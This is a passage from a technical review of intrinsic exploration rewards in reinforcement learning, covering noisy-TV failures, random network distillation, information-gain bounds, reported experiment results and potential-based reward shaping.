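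*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a similar test in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. One of the agent's actions filled about half of its view with random values. Agents with a plain prediction-error reward then visited far fewer states, while agents whose reward corrected for the estimated noise were almost unaffected.

### Random network distillation

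The RND reward is the squared distance between the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second, the predictor, learns to copy the first on the observations the agent sees.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. Ordinary training did not generalise so well that the predictor copied the random network perfectly on inputs it had never seen. If it had, the reward would have vanished before the agent had explored anything.

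The fixed target removes two of the four causes of error, because its output is not random and the predictor has enough capacity to learn it. But the input can still be random. A television with white noise shows a new picture every time, so the predictor keeps receiving observations it has not been trained on. Whether the reward fades therefore depends on what the designer feeds into the networks. It fades if the input is the agent's position, which recurs, but not if the input includes the picture on the screen.

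The reward also doesn't track the number of visits exactly. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) replaces the single random network with several, which makes the reward more consistent across states. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target from a normal distribution instead, which makes it possible to calculate how the reward converges. The calculation assumes that targets for different states are independent, but neural networks may produce related targets for similar states.

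Normalising the reward can slow its fading. Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns, to keep it on a consistent scale. As the predictor's errors shrink everywhere, the divisor shrinks too, so the reward the agent receives may fall more slowly than the errors.

### Learning progress

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the one-step version of Schmidhuber's reward for model improvement as

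reward = error before the update − error after the update

with both errors measured on the transition that the agent has just observed. In a predictable place, the reward is high while the model is improving and fades once it has learned. On random outcomes there is nothing to learn, so the reward should be close to zero.

The reward for reducing prediction error on random outcomes may not be quite zero, because the model is tested on the same outcome it has just trained on. For example, if a model predicts a fair coin coded as 0 or 1 and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result, its error on that flip falls by a tenth. The average error before each update is 0.5 whatever the model predicts, so the reward averages 0.05 per flip, forever. If the error after the update were measured on a fresh flip, the average improvement would be exactly zero. The reward would also fade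 if the learning rate fell over time.

A related measure, compression progress, rewards updates that shorten the description of everything the agent has recorded. Whether this reward runs out can depend on the description language. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs one language for an idealised learner in which every update after the first earns at least one unit, so the total grows forever, and another in which every update after the first earns nothing.

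### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards the agent for being where its actions make a difference. Its formula uses mutual information, which Aubret and colleagues define as the fall in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The empowerment of a state is the largest mutual information between the agent's action and the resulting state, over all ways of choosing the action at random. Multi-step versions use a sequence of actions and the final observation.

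In the corridor, the three actions lead from a middle cell to three different cells, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the side room, moving left and standing still have the same result, so the room gives only 1 bit. These values stay the same however often the agent visits. With a weight of 1 per bit, an agent in a middle cell would gain a net reward of 0.58 per step after the step penalty, and without discounting it would never go to the goal.

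### Information gain and its ceiling

Information gain measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the environment. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis about how the environment works and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its reward is the resulting fall in their entropy. The expected gain is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the next observation.

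Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The first flip has an average surprisal of 0.81 bits but an expected information gain of 0.31 bits, because the rest of the surprisal comes from the randomness of the fair coin. Once the agent has seen tails, it knows the coin is fair. Every further flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the information gain is zero.

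This reward has a ceiling if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. Let H₀ be that uncertainty and Hₜ the expected uncertainty after t observations. The expected gain from observation t is Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ, so when we add up the gains all the intermediate terms cancel:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ) = H₀ − Hₜ ≤ H₀

Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the total information the agent can expect to gain is at most its initial uncertainty. Discounting does not raise this limit, because each expected gain is at least zero.

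This ceiling also limits how much expected task return the agent can lose, by the earlier bound. For example, with 8 equally likely possibilities, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the agent earns a reward of 2 for each bit it learns and maximises the combined reward, it never gives up more than 3 × 2 = 6 units of expected task return.

If the side room reveals all 3 bits on arrival, the agent makes a detour and loses 4 by doing so. If the room reveals one bit per step, the agent has to stay for two more steps and loses 6 in total. That equals what it earns, so the detour is no better than the direct route. No other way of dividing up the information can keep the agent there longer, whereas there is no limit on how long a coin-flipping machine can keep an agent that is rewarded for prediction error.

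The guarantee applies to the average loss over the eight possibilities, weighted by the agent's initial beliefs, and the loss in any one of them can be larger. It also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly and takes them into account when it plans. Formally, the agent solves a Bayes-adaptive MDP, an MDP whose state includes everything the agent has observed so far. The facts must also stay fixed, and the agent must remember them. If a new arrangement appears in every episode, or the designer resets the agent's beliefs, the agent can lose up to 6 units each time.

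### Fading as certainty grows

An agent in a real environment rarely starts with a short list of hypotheses. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove a weaker result for a much larger set of hypotheses. They assume that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise of constant size. The agent's initial beliefs must give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and the data must be able to distinguish the true model from the others. Under these assumptions, as the number of observations grows, the information gain from one more observation converges to zero, and the value of a policy under the combined reward converges to its value for the task alone.

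How fast this happens depends on how hard the function is to learn. For one standard type of model, they derive a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of how smooth the function is. With α = 2 and two dimensions, the rate is n^(−1/3), so a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as many observations. With ten dimensions it takes 10 million times as many. The rate applies to data that the agent collects passively or at random, and a well-chosen exploration strategy might do better.

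An information reward that fades to zero can still add up without limit, as the count bonus does. Suppose the agent wants to learn a single number that could take any value, each measurement has normally distributed noise, and the agent's initial uncertainty has the same spread as the noise. After n measurements it has gained ½ log₂(1 + n) bits, which is 2 bits after 15 measurements and 5 bits after 1,023. The total keeps growing because the agent can always learn another decimal place. The entropy ceiling does not apply, because an exact real number contains infinitely many bits. A per-step penalty soon makes it better to stop measuring, however, since the nth measurement adds only about 0.72/n bits.

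Keeping exact beliefs about a large neural network is impractical, so designers often train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. Caron and colleagues derive this measure from the expected information gain, which equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict that a screen will show noise, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. In a small demonstration, prediction entropy rose in the noisier regions, but the estimated information gain stayed low there because the networks had ample data.

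### Tests with a noisy television in 2026

Bhaskara and Wang compared several measures in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each with a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always showed the same picture, while each cell in the other half showed a new random picture on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side and received no task reward. A model learned to predict the picture in each cell. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the half it could learn, over five runs.

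Curiosity-Critic rewards the current prediction error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors left after each model update. If the estimate is too low for a noisy cell, the agent keeps returning to it, which gives the critic more data until the estimate rises and the reward falls. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps.

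| Reward | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 | 0.06 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 0.08 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 0.11 |
| None, random movement | 2.35 | 0.38 |
| Learning progress, one step | 2.94 | 0.40 |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 0.79 |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 | 0.21 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0.15 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. With the prediction-error reward, the agent got stuck in the noisy half within a few thousand steps, and the model learned almost nothing useful. The two RND agents had the same reward formula but different inputs, and only the one that received the random picture failed. In the last 5,000 steps, the Curiosity-Critic agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 52.8% for RND with positions and 42.6% for random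 movement.

The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. A count bonus fades equally in both halves, so an agent that spread its visits evenly would spend half its time in the learnable one, about as much as RND with positions. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, and the way the agent learned from the reward may have contributed. Random movement was also a strong baseline, because the grid had no walls and the agent started next to the learnable half.

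In a broader test, Joseph and colleagues ran each method five times on each of twelve tasks, six in MiniGrid and six with simulated robots or continuous puzzles. Five of the twelve tasks added random input that depended on the agent's actions. The agents again received no task reward, and the experimenters measured how often the agents happened to complete the task or how much of the environment they covered.

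The Conditional Information Gain (CIG) reward starts from the disagreement between five networks and subtracts the part that earlier steps in the same plan already account for. An agent that plans to examine one uncertain spot twice therefore gets little reward for the second look. The plans are about 15 steps long. Plan2Explore, an older method, uses the same kind of disagreement without the subtraction.

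With the random input, only CIG and Plan2Explore still completed a substantial number of MiniGrid tasks, and CIG did better in all three environments. RND, a prediction-error reward and three other methods fell to almost none in each. Without the random input, a method that rewards visits to widely spread states completed about twice as many episodes as CIG in one environment. Results on the robot tasks were more mixed. In a maze with a four-legged robot, CIG kept nearly all its coverage. In a puzzle with buttons, the noise did less damage, and RND kept most of its coverage too. One method that multiplied an episodic reward by the disagreement did better with the noise than without it, which Joseph and colleagues could not explain.

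The entropy ceiling does not apply to CIG. With five networks, the exact calculation could yield at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and a single observation might provide all of it. Joseph and colleagues therefore simplify the formula so that the reward keeps distinguishing between later steps, but the result is no longer a strict bound on information gain. On steps with nothing to learn, the reward settles at a constant that depends on the noise level. This makes no difference in plans of fixed length, but in a task that ends at a goal, a positive constant would reward each extra step and a negative one would penalise it.

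### An alarm and a display

A reward that limits the damage to the task may still lead the agent to learn the wrong things. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on, but the agent is not told whether the alarm will ring. When it presses a button in play mode, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a fair coin, a rule the agent already knows. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

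They compare policies by whether the record from one could be used to simulate the record from another. An agent that has inspected can flip coins to simulate everything the display would have shown. An agent that has chosen play cannot reconstruct the answer that inspection would have given, because any finite period of silence is consistent with both a later alarm and no alarm. In the worst case, it can only guess. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative than play.

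Several common rewards favour the display nonetheless:

- A count bonus of 1/√n on each type of observation pays more for a varied stream. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, so its count rises quickly. Over 1,000 steps, an inspecting agent can earn at most about 65, while an agent that keeps pressing the right button in play mode earns at least about 85. The proof covers every time limit of 64 steps or more. With no limit, all policies tie, because every total is infinite.
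- Surprisal pays for the colour, which is worth 1 bit each time the display changes. The best policy skips inspection for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- Empowerment pays for control over the digit, also worth 1 bit at each display step. Once the display is off, it pays nothing.

An agent rewarded for information gain prefers inspecting to only listening under any finite time limit or any discount factor below 1. The preference disappears only when the agent adds up gains over an infinite future without discounting. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, an alarm never rings with probability ½, rings at the first opportunity with probability ¼, at the second with probability ⅛, and so on, which makes the initial uncertainty 2 bits. Inspecting gains all 2 bits at once, but an agent that only listens gains the same total in the end, because the probability of a later alarm shrinks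 towards zero as the silence continues.

This tie requires infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that with a finite number of possible worlds, each with some initial probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain. This is because a small average error then forces a small error in every world, since no world's error can exceed the average error divided by the probability of the least likely world. The alarm example has no least likely world, because the possible delays have ever smaller probabilities. Viteri and colleagues also extend the result to some infinite sets of worlds under further conditions.

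### Paying for changes of belief

Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other ways to reward an agent for changing its beliefs. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the probabilities, the absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. All four rewards favour inspection in the alarm environment when the agent discounts future rewards.

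They differ in an example with 16 equally likely worlds, each identified by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one after another. The table gives the total undiscounted rewards.

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

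The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour the action that reveals less at any discount factor of 0.9 or more. The absolute reward is 1 each time the agent rules out half of the remaining worlds, so three small steps give more reward than one large one. The expected information and Brier rewards are differences in a fixed score for the agent's beliefs. The intermediate scores cancel when we add up the rewards, so without discounting the agent gets no extra reward for learning in several steps.

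Viteri and colleagues also calculated the best policies, without training, for 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. Some had noisy sensors, delayed observations or irreversible choices, and others had randomly generated rules. They compared six methods: rewards based on information, Brier scores and counts; random actions; and two objectives of their own, which minimise the average or the largest error in imitating other policies. For each set, they tested whether policies of various lengths could reproduce the records of all six methods' three-step policies to within an error of 0.02.

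| Method | Sets reproduced after 3 steps | After 4 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 of 22 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Visit count | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average imitation error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum imitation error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The information and Brier rewards did better than counts with four or five steps, but neither was best at five. A separate comparison tested three-step policies on the four-step plan that was hardest to imitate. The objective based on average imitation error beat Brier in 18 of 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. However, Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier test on ten sets, for which they fixed the success criteria in advance, a similar objective tied with Brier five times and lost five times.

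## How training with an information reward draws agents off task

If an information reward fades to zero, the best policy ends up the same as for the task alone. But an agent learns from its own experience, and while the information reward lasts, the agent gathers much of that experience where it can earn that reward. By the time the reward is gone, the agent may have almost stopped trying the actions that lead to the goal.

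### What a spent bonus leaves behind

The direct route to the goal is five moves to the right. An agent that moves at random in the corridor takes this route in one episode out of 243. If it finds the side room first and learns to go there, until it moves right only once in 20 actions, it takes the direct route in only one episode out of 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

If the bonus then disappears, the agent has little reason to change. With a limit of 50 steps and a step cost of 1, every episode that misses the goal returns −50, whichever way the agent moved. An algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to above-average returns therefore learns nothing from these episodes. The agent is stuck near a local optimum, a policy that small changes hardly improve although a very different policy would do much better. Some algorithms escape more easily. For example, an agent that starts with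 high estimates for untried actions will eventually try them.

In some tasks, the bonus cannot lead the agent away from the goal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a task in which the agent reproduces a dictated sequence, and each correct item lets it continue for one more step. A longer episode can only add to a bonus that is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed. The best policy for the task therefore also collects the most bonus, whatever the weight. (If the task reward comes only at the end, the proof also needs a discount factor close to 1.)

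### A reward that changes faster than the estimates

Many learning algorithms estimate the return from each action and move the estimate a small step towards each new result. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that these algorithms are typically designed for a fixed reward function, so they adapt slowly when the reward for exploring changes. According to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), a bonus for reaching new areas also persists in the estimates after the agent has collected it.

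Suppose the agent in the corridor knows both routes, and the side room has so far yielded 6 on the first visit in every episode. The agent's estimates are 7 for the detour and 5 for the direct route. The bonus then disappears, so a detour returns only 1. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, the estimate after n more detours is

1 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ

This falls below 5 after four more detours. If the agent moves its estimate only a hundredth of the way each time, it makes 41 detours. The harm is temporary here because the agent already knows a better route.

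The size of the bonus and how fast it fades both affect how well an agent learns. A large bonus can distort training and add noise that changes over time, according to *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021).

The model that produces the bonus can also be too slow to adapt when the environment changes. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested prediction-error bonuses on 14 Atari games, and in Q*bert the bonuses lowered the score. The model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned about the same bonus and the agent had little guidance on where to explore.

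More recently, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of outdated bonuses directly. In *CIG-RL*, they trained a simulated mobile sensor to find gas leaks in a square area 60 metres wide. (The method is unrelated to the CIG reward described earlier.) The sensor updates its beliefs about the source after each measurement and receives a curiosity bonus when a neural network fails to predict how those beliefs change. The learning algorithm repeatedly reuses stored experience and normally recalculates the bonus each time, so a change that the network has since learned to predict earns little.

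When Lee and colleagues reused the original curiosity rewards instead, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 95.4%, and the average distance travelled in successful searches rose from 80.2 to 90.4 metres. In a noisier environment, success fell from 95.0% to 92.8% and the distance rose from 86.2 to 96.2 metres.

### Early speed and final performance in robots

In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested whether an information reward helps simulated robots learn. The reward was predictive information, the mutual information between successive sensor readings. It is high when the readings vary but each one predicts the next, so it favours varied, regular movement. It does not fade as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.

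In the first task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a moving cart and keep it upright. A balanced pole hardly changes its angle, so an agent that succeeds at the task produces little predictive information. In 100 runs per setting, the added reward sped up learning over roughly the first 4,000 policy updates. By then, agents with the largest weight, 5% of the maximum task reward, had fallen behind agents with no added reward. Agents with the smallest weight, 1.25%, stayed ahead, but the differences were not significant.

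In the second task, a six-legged robot learned to walk, and its task reward rose smoothly with distance. The information reward had no noticeable effect. In the third, a six-legged robot had to escape a walled arena and earned task reward only outside it. The table shows roughly how many policy updates the robot needed to escape reliably, averaged over 30 runs.

| Wall height | No information reward | Information reward, weight 1% |
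|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The information reward helped more when the escape was harder, but robots trained with it had equal or lower final performance than robots without it in every version of the task. Zahedi and colleagues therefore advised against adding predictive information to the task reward, except in hard tasks where early success matters more than final performance.

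The information reward was still present at the end of training, so the lower final performance may reflect a different best policy rather than a failure to learn. Zahedi and colleagues kept the reward's weight constant so that the robots would stay curious, but after seeing the results they suggested lowering it over time. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still identifies a gap in research on how the weight should change during training.

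In the search for gas leaks, the curiosity reward did fade to a low value during training. Lee and colleagues tried five weights and tested each trained agent in 1,000 new scenarios.

| Curiosity weight | Success | Distance | Success, noisier | Distance, noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.0% | 83.0 m | 92.1% | 88.8 m |
| 1 | 95.6% | 81.6 m | 93.0% | 86.4 m |
| 2.5 | 97.1% | 78.4 m | 93.3% | 85.6 m |
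| 5 | 98.3% | 80.2 m | 95.0% | 86.2 m |
| 10 | 97.6% | 85.8 m | 94.6% | 91.7 m |

Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 lengthened successful searches by 6% to 7%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to excessive exploration early in training. The success rates at these two weights are too close to tell apart with 1,000 scenarios.

Even with the largest weight, the agents did better than agents trained without curiosity, which succeeded in 91.8% and 88.3% of searches and travelled 88.5 and 97.5 metres. However, the reward that Lee and colleagues call extrinsic already includes a reward for information gain, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a second information reward, not of adding one to a pure task reward.

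### Atari games and the dance with skulls

Much of the early evidence comes from Atari games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to collect keys, open doors and avoid deadly obstacles, and even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between rewards. In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested RND on this game and five others, training most agents for about two billion frames. They compared RND with PPO alone and with an agent that received a prediction-error bonus. The table gives the average final scores.

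| Game | No added reward | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so at the boundary the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. The prediction-error agent scored far below the agent with no bonus.

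The RND agent did much better, but once it had obtained all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest that the bonus stays high because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

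The set-up may have given the agent little reason to avoid danger. The agent had already collected the task rewards it knew how to get, so it had little task reward left to lose by dying. Its return from the bonus also continued past the end of each game. Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour without reporting how often it occurred or how many points the agent lost by it. The loss may have been small, since the behaviour began only when the agent had run out of familiar task rewards.

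The task reward can also keep the agent at a local optimum. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors. Opening easier doors earns points immediately but uses up the keys. The RND bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent rarely finished the level.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, asked how much of the reported progress came from the bonuses. Earlier papers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so they gave every agent the same algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames. They compared pseudo-counts, RND and another prediction-error bonus with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the best action it knows and occasionally a random one. They tuned each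 bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs per setting, then used the same settings on other games.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, and one pseudo-count method reached 5,000, while ε-greedy agents did poorly. On five of the six hard games, however, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration, and in Gravitar ε-greedy did significantly better. On an older set of five mostly easy games, pseudo-counts lowered performance in all but one, while RND and the other prediction-error bonus only matched ε-greedy.

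These results show that a weight chosen for one game can be wrong for another. They are weaker evidence against RND as Burda and colleagues used it, because the benchmark's agents trained for about a tenth as many frames and without several techniques that had contributed to RND's score. Chen and colleagues later compared ways of using bonuses on 61 Atari games.

### Losing track of unexplored places

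An agent may also abandon a promising place because it has used up the bonus on the way there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. They describe an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and finds plenty of bonus there. By the time it has explored all of the east maze, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the west maze. It has already collected the bonus along that route, so there is no bonus left to lead it back.

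Forgetting is essential to the problem. Aubret and colleagues explain that an agent struggles to keep a correct estimate for a distant area it no longer visits. If the agent remembered that the far half of the maze still offered a bonus, the empty path would only delay it. Letting the bonus grow back over time does not solve the problem, because the agent may explore the two mazes in the same way again and lose track of the same place.

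Even an agent that remembers a distant place may have trouble returning to it. Most agents take some random actions to find new things, and one wrong action can spoil a long, precise route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment. For example, if a route needs 100 correct actions in a row and the agent gets one in 20 wrong, it arrives in only 0.6% of attempts. If it gets one in 100 wrong, it arrives in 37%, but it explores very little once there.

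Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and the actions that led there. It repeatedly chooses a place, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. It then trains a policy to imitate the best routes under random disturbances. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,618. Go-Explore scored 6,954 in Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored no points under the same conditions.

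These scores do not show how much detachment had held earlier agents back, because the main version of Go-Explore returned to places by restoring a saved state of the game. This removes the difficulty of getting there, and an ordinary agent cannot do it.

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a second agent a count bonus based on the same description of the robot's states that Go-Explore used. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as in Go-Explore's exploration phase, this agent had found no task reward. It had touched and grasped the object at least once in all 20 runs. But in 18 of them it had touched the object at least ten times as often as it had grasped it, although grasps often earned some of the highest bonuses. This suggests derailment, because the agent had discovered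 how to grasp the object but could not do so reliably.

In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested the second half of Go-Explore's procedure, in which the agent explores after reaching a chosen place. They turned this step on and off within the same algorithm, in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. Agents that explored after arriving reached more varied states and performed better. These results support including the step, but they do not show whether Go-Explore's archive prevents detachment.

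### People in a random environment

People can also keep exploring a place that offers only variety. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 63 people click through a network of pictures, each with three buttons, to find a goal picture five times. Six pictures in a row led to the goals. At the fourth, one button led to a region of 50 other pictures, none of them goals. On each picture there, two buttons led to another of the 50 at random and the third led back out.

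Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not that the network would in practice always take them to the same one. Modirshanechi and colleagues randomly assigned that goal's value, so after the first round some participants had already found the best reward, while others could still hope for more.

Over the next four rounds, participants whose goal was worth less searched longer before returning to it (the correlation between goal value and search length was about −0.49) and spent a larger share of their time in the random region (about −0.54). The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region, although they had nothing more to gain.

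Poor memory doesn't easily explain this behaviour. When the participants later drew a map of the network, at least 75% correctly drew each link on the path from the dead ends to the last picture before the goals, and 30 of the 57 people in the analysis drew the whole path.

Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded two people who did not finish and four who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, whom they considered inattentive. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. If they were exploring instead, the published results understate exploration in that group and overstate the effect of expected reward.

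Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the participants' choices. One was rewarded for novelty, one for surprise and one for information gain, and the fourth had no information reward. The algorithm with the novelty reward, which was higher for pictures the participant had seldom seen, fitted best. In the last round, it predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% by chance. An agent rewarded for information gain would eventually stop seeking out the random region. The novelty result resembles the example from Viteri and colleagues in which a count bonus favours a changing display over a useful inspection.

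Seeking novelty is sometimes reasonable. It also best explained people's choices in an earlier experiment, reported in *Novelty is not surprise*, where it was a natural way to look for a reward whose location they did not know. In the newer experiment, the 2-franc group also had good reason to look for a better goal, though they searched the random region more than was useful.

The comparison shows that people and agents with a novelty reward can behave similarly in the same environment, but not that the same process causes the behaviour. The fitted algorithms had about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of the data rather than theories of how people think. They also built the effect of expected reward into all four algorithms, so the evidence for that effect comes from the differences between the groups. Clicking took participants' time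 but carried no other penalty, so the experiment does not show whether a penalty for each step would have made them stop sooner.

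## Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An added reward cannot draw the agent off task if the agent loses as much reward on leaving a place as it gained on arriving. The reward can still guide the agent while it learns, but no policy can collect more of it than any other. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Most information rewards do not have this property, so later researchers have looked for ways to convert them into rewards that do.

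### Differences in potential

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem on potential-based shaping, a policy is best with the added reward if and only if it is best without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

Suppose the side room in the corridor has a potential of 6, every other cell has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.95.

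| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Entering the room | 0.95 × 6 − 0 = 5.7 |
| Staying for a step | 0.95 × 6 − 6 = −0.3 |
| Leaving | 0.95 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

An agent that enters and leaves at once receives 5.7 and loses 6 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 5.7, so the net reward for the visit is zero. If the agent stays one extra step, the total is 5.7 − 0.285 − 5.415, which is also zero. Even an agent that never leaves gains nothing, because it loses 0.3 on every later step, and those losses add up to 5.7 after discounting.

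The proof adds up the shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a discounted task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on where the agent started, so the agent's choices cannot affect it. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking does not change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose return is 2 below the best with shaping is still exactly 2 below the best without it.

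### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse mentioned earlier: apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe in every environment.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose an added reward depends only on where each move starts and ends. If all routes between any two places earned the same total added reward, that total would be the difference between the two places' potentials. So if the reward is not potential-based, there must be two routes between the same places that earn different totals. Suppose the first route earns 2 more than the second. In a task where the second route is worth 1 more, the added reward makes the first look better by 1, and the agent takes the wrong route.

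A reward of another form can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the one-time bonus of 3 in the side room was. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to the reward that preserve a given task's best policies.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

When an episode ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) may not be zero, and the agent's actions can affect it by determining where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of 0, moving to the first gives 1,000γ and moving to the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first state, despite its lower task reward, for any γ above 10/99,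 or about 0.10.

Grześ earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move. This does not work, because the same difference in potential could occur between the two states just before the end, and the agent would never lose the reward it gained there. The final state must instead have zero potential, so that the shaping reward on the last move removes whatever potential the agent still holds. The same applies when a time limit ends the episode. A state that is final in one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

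If the program treats a time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of later rewards, the potential should keep its value. The estimate already includes the future loss of that potential, so setting it to zero would deduct it twice.

The rule also explains the earlier result that a constant step cost can change the best policy only in tasks that end. With γ = 0.95, a potential of 20 in every state gives a shaping reward of 19 − 20 = −1 on every step, which is the corridor's step cost. In a task that never ends, a constant step cost is therefore potential-based shaping. In a task that ends, the final step would have to cost 20 instead of 1 for the step costs to be potential-based shaping.

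### What the agent gains

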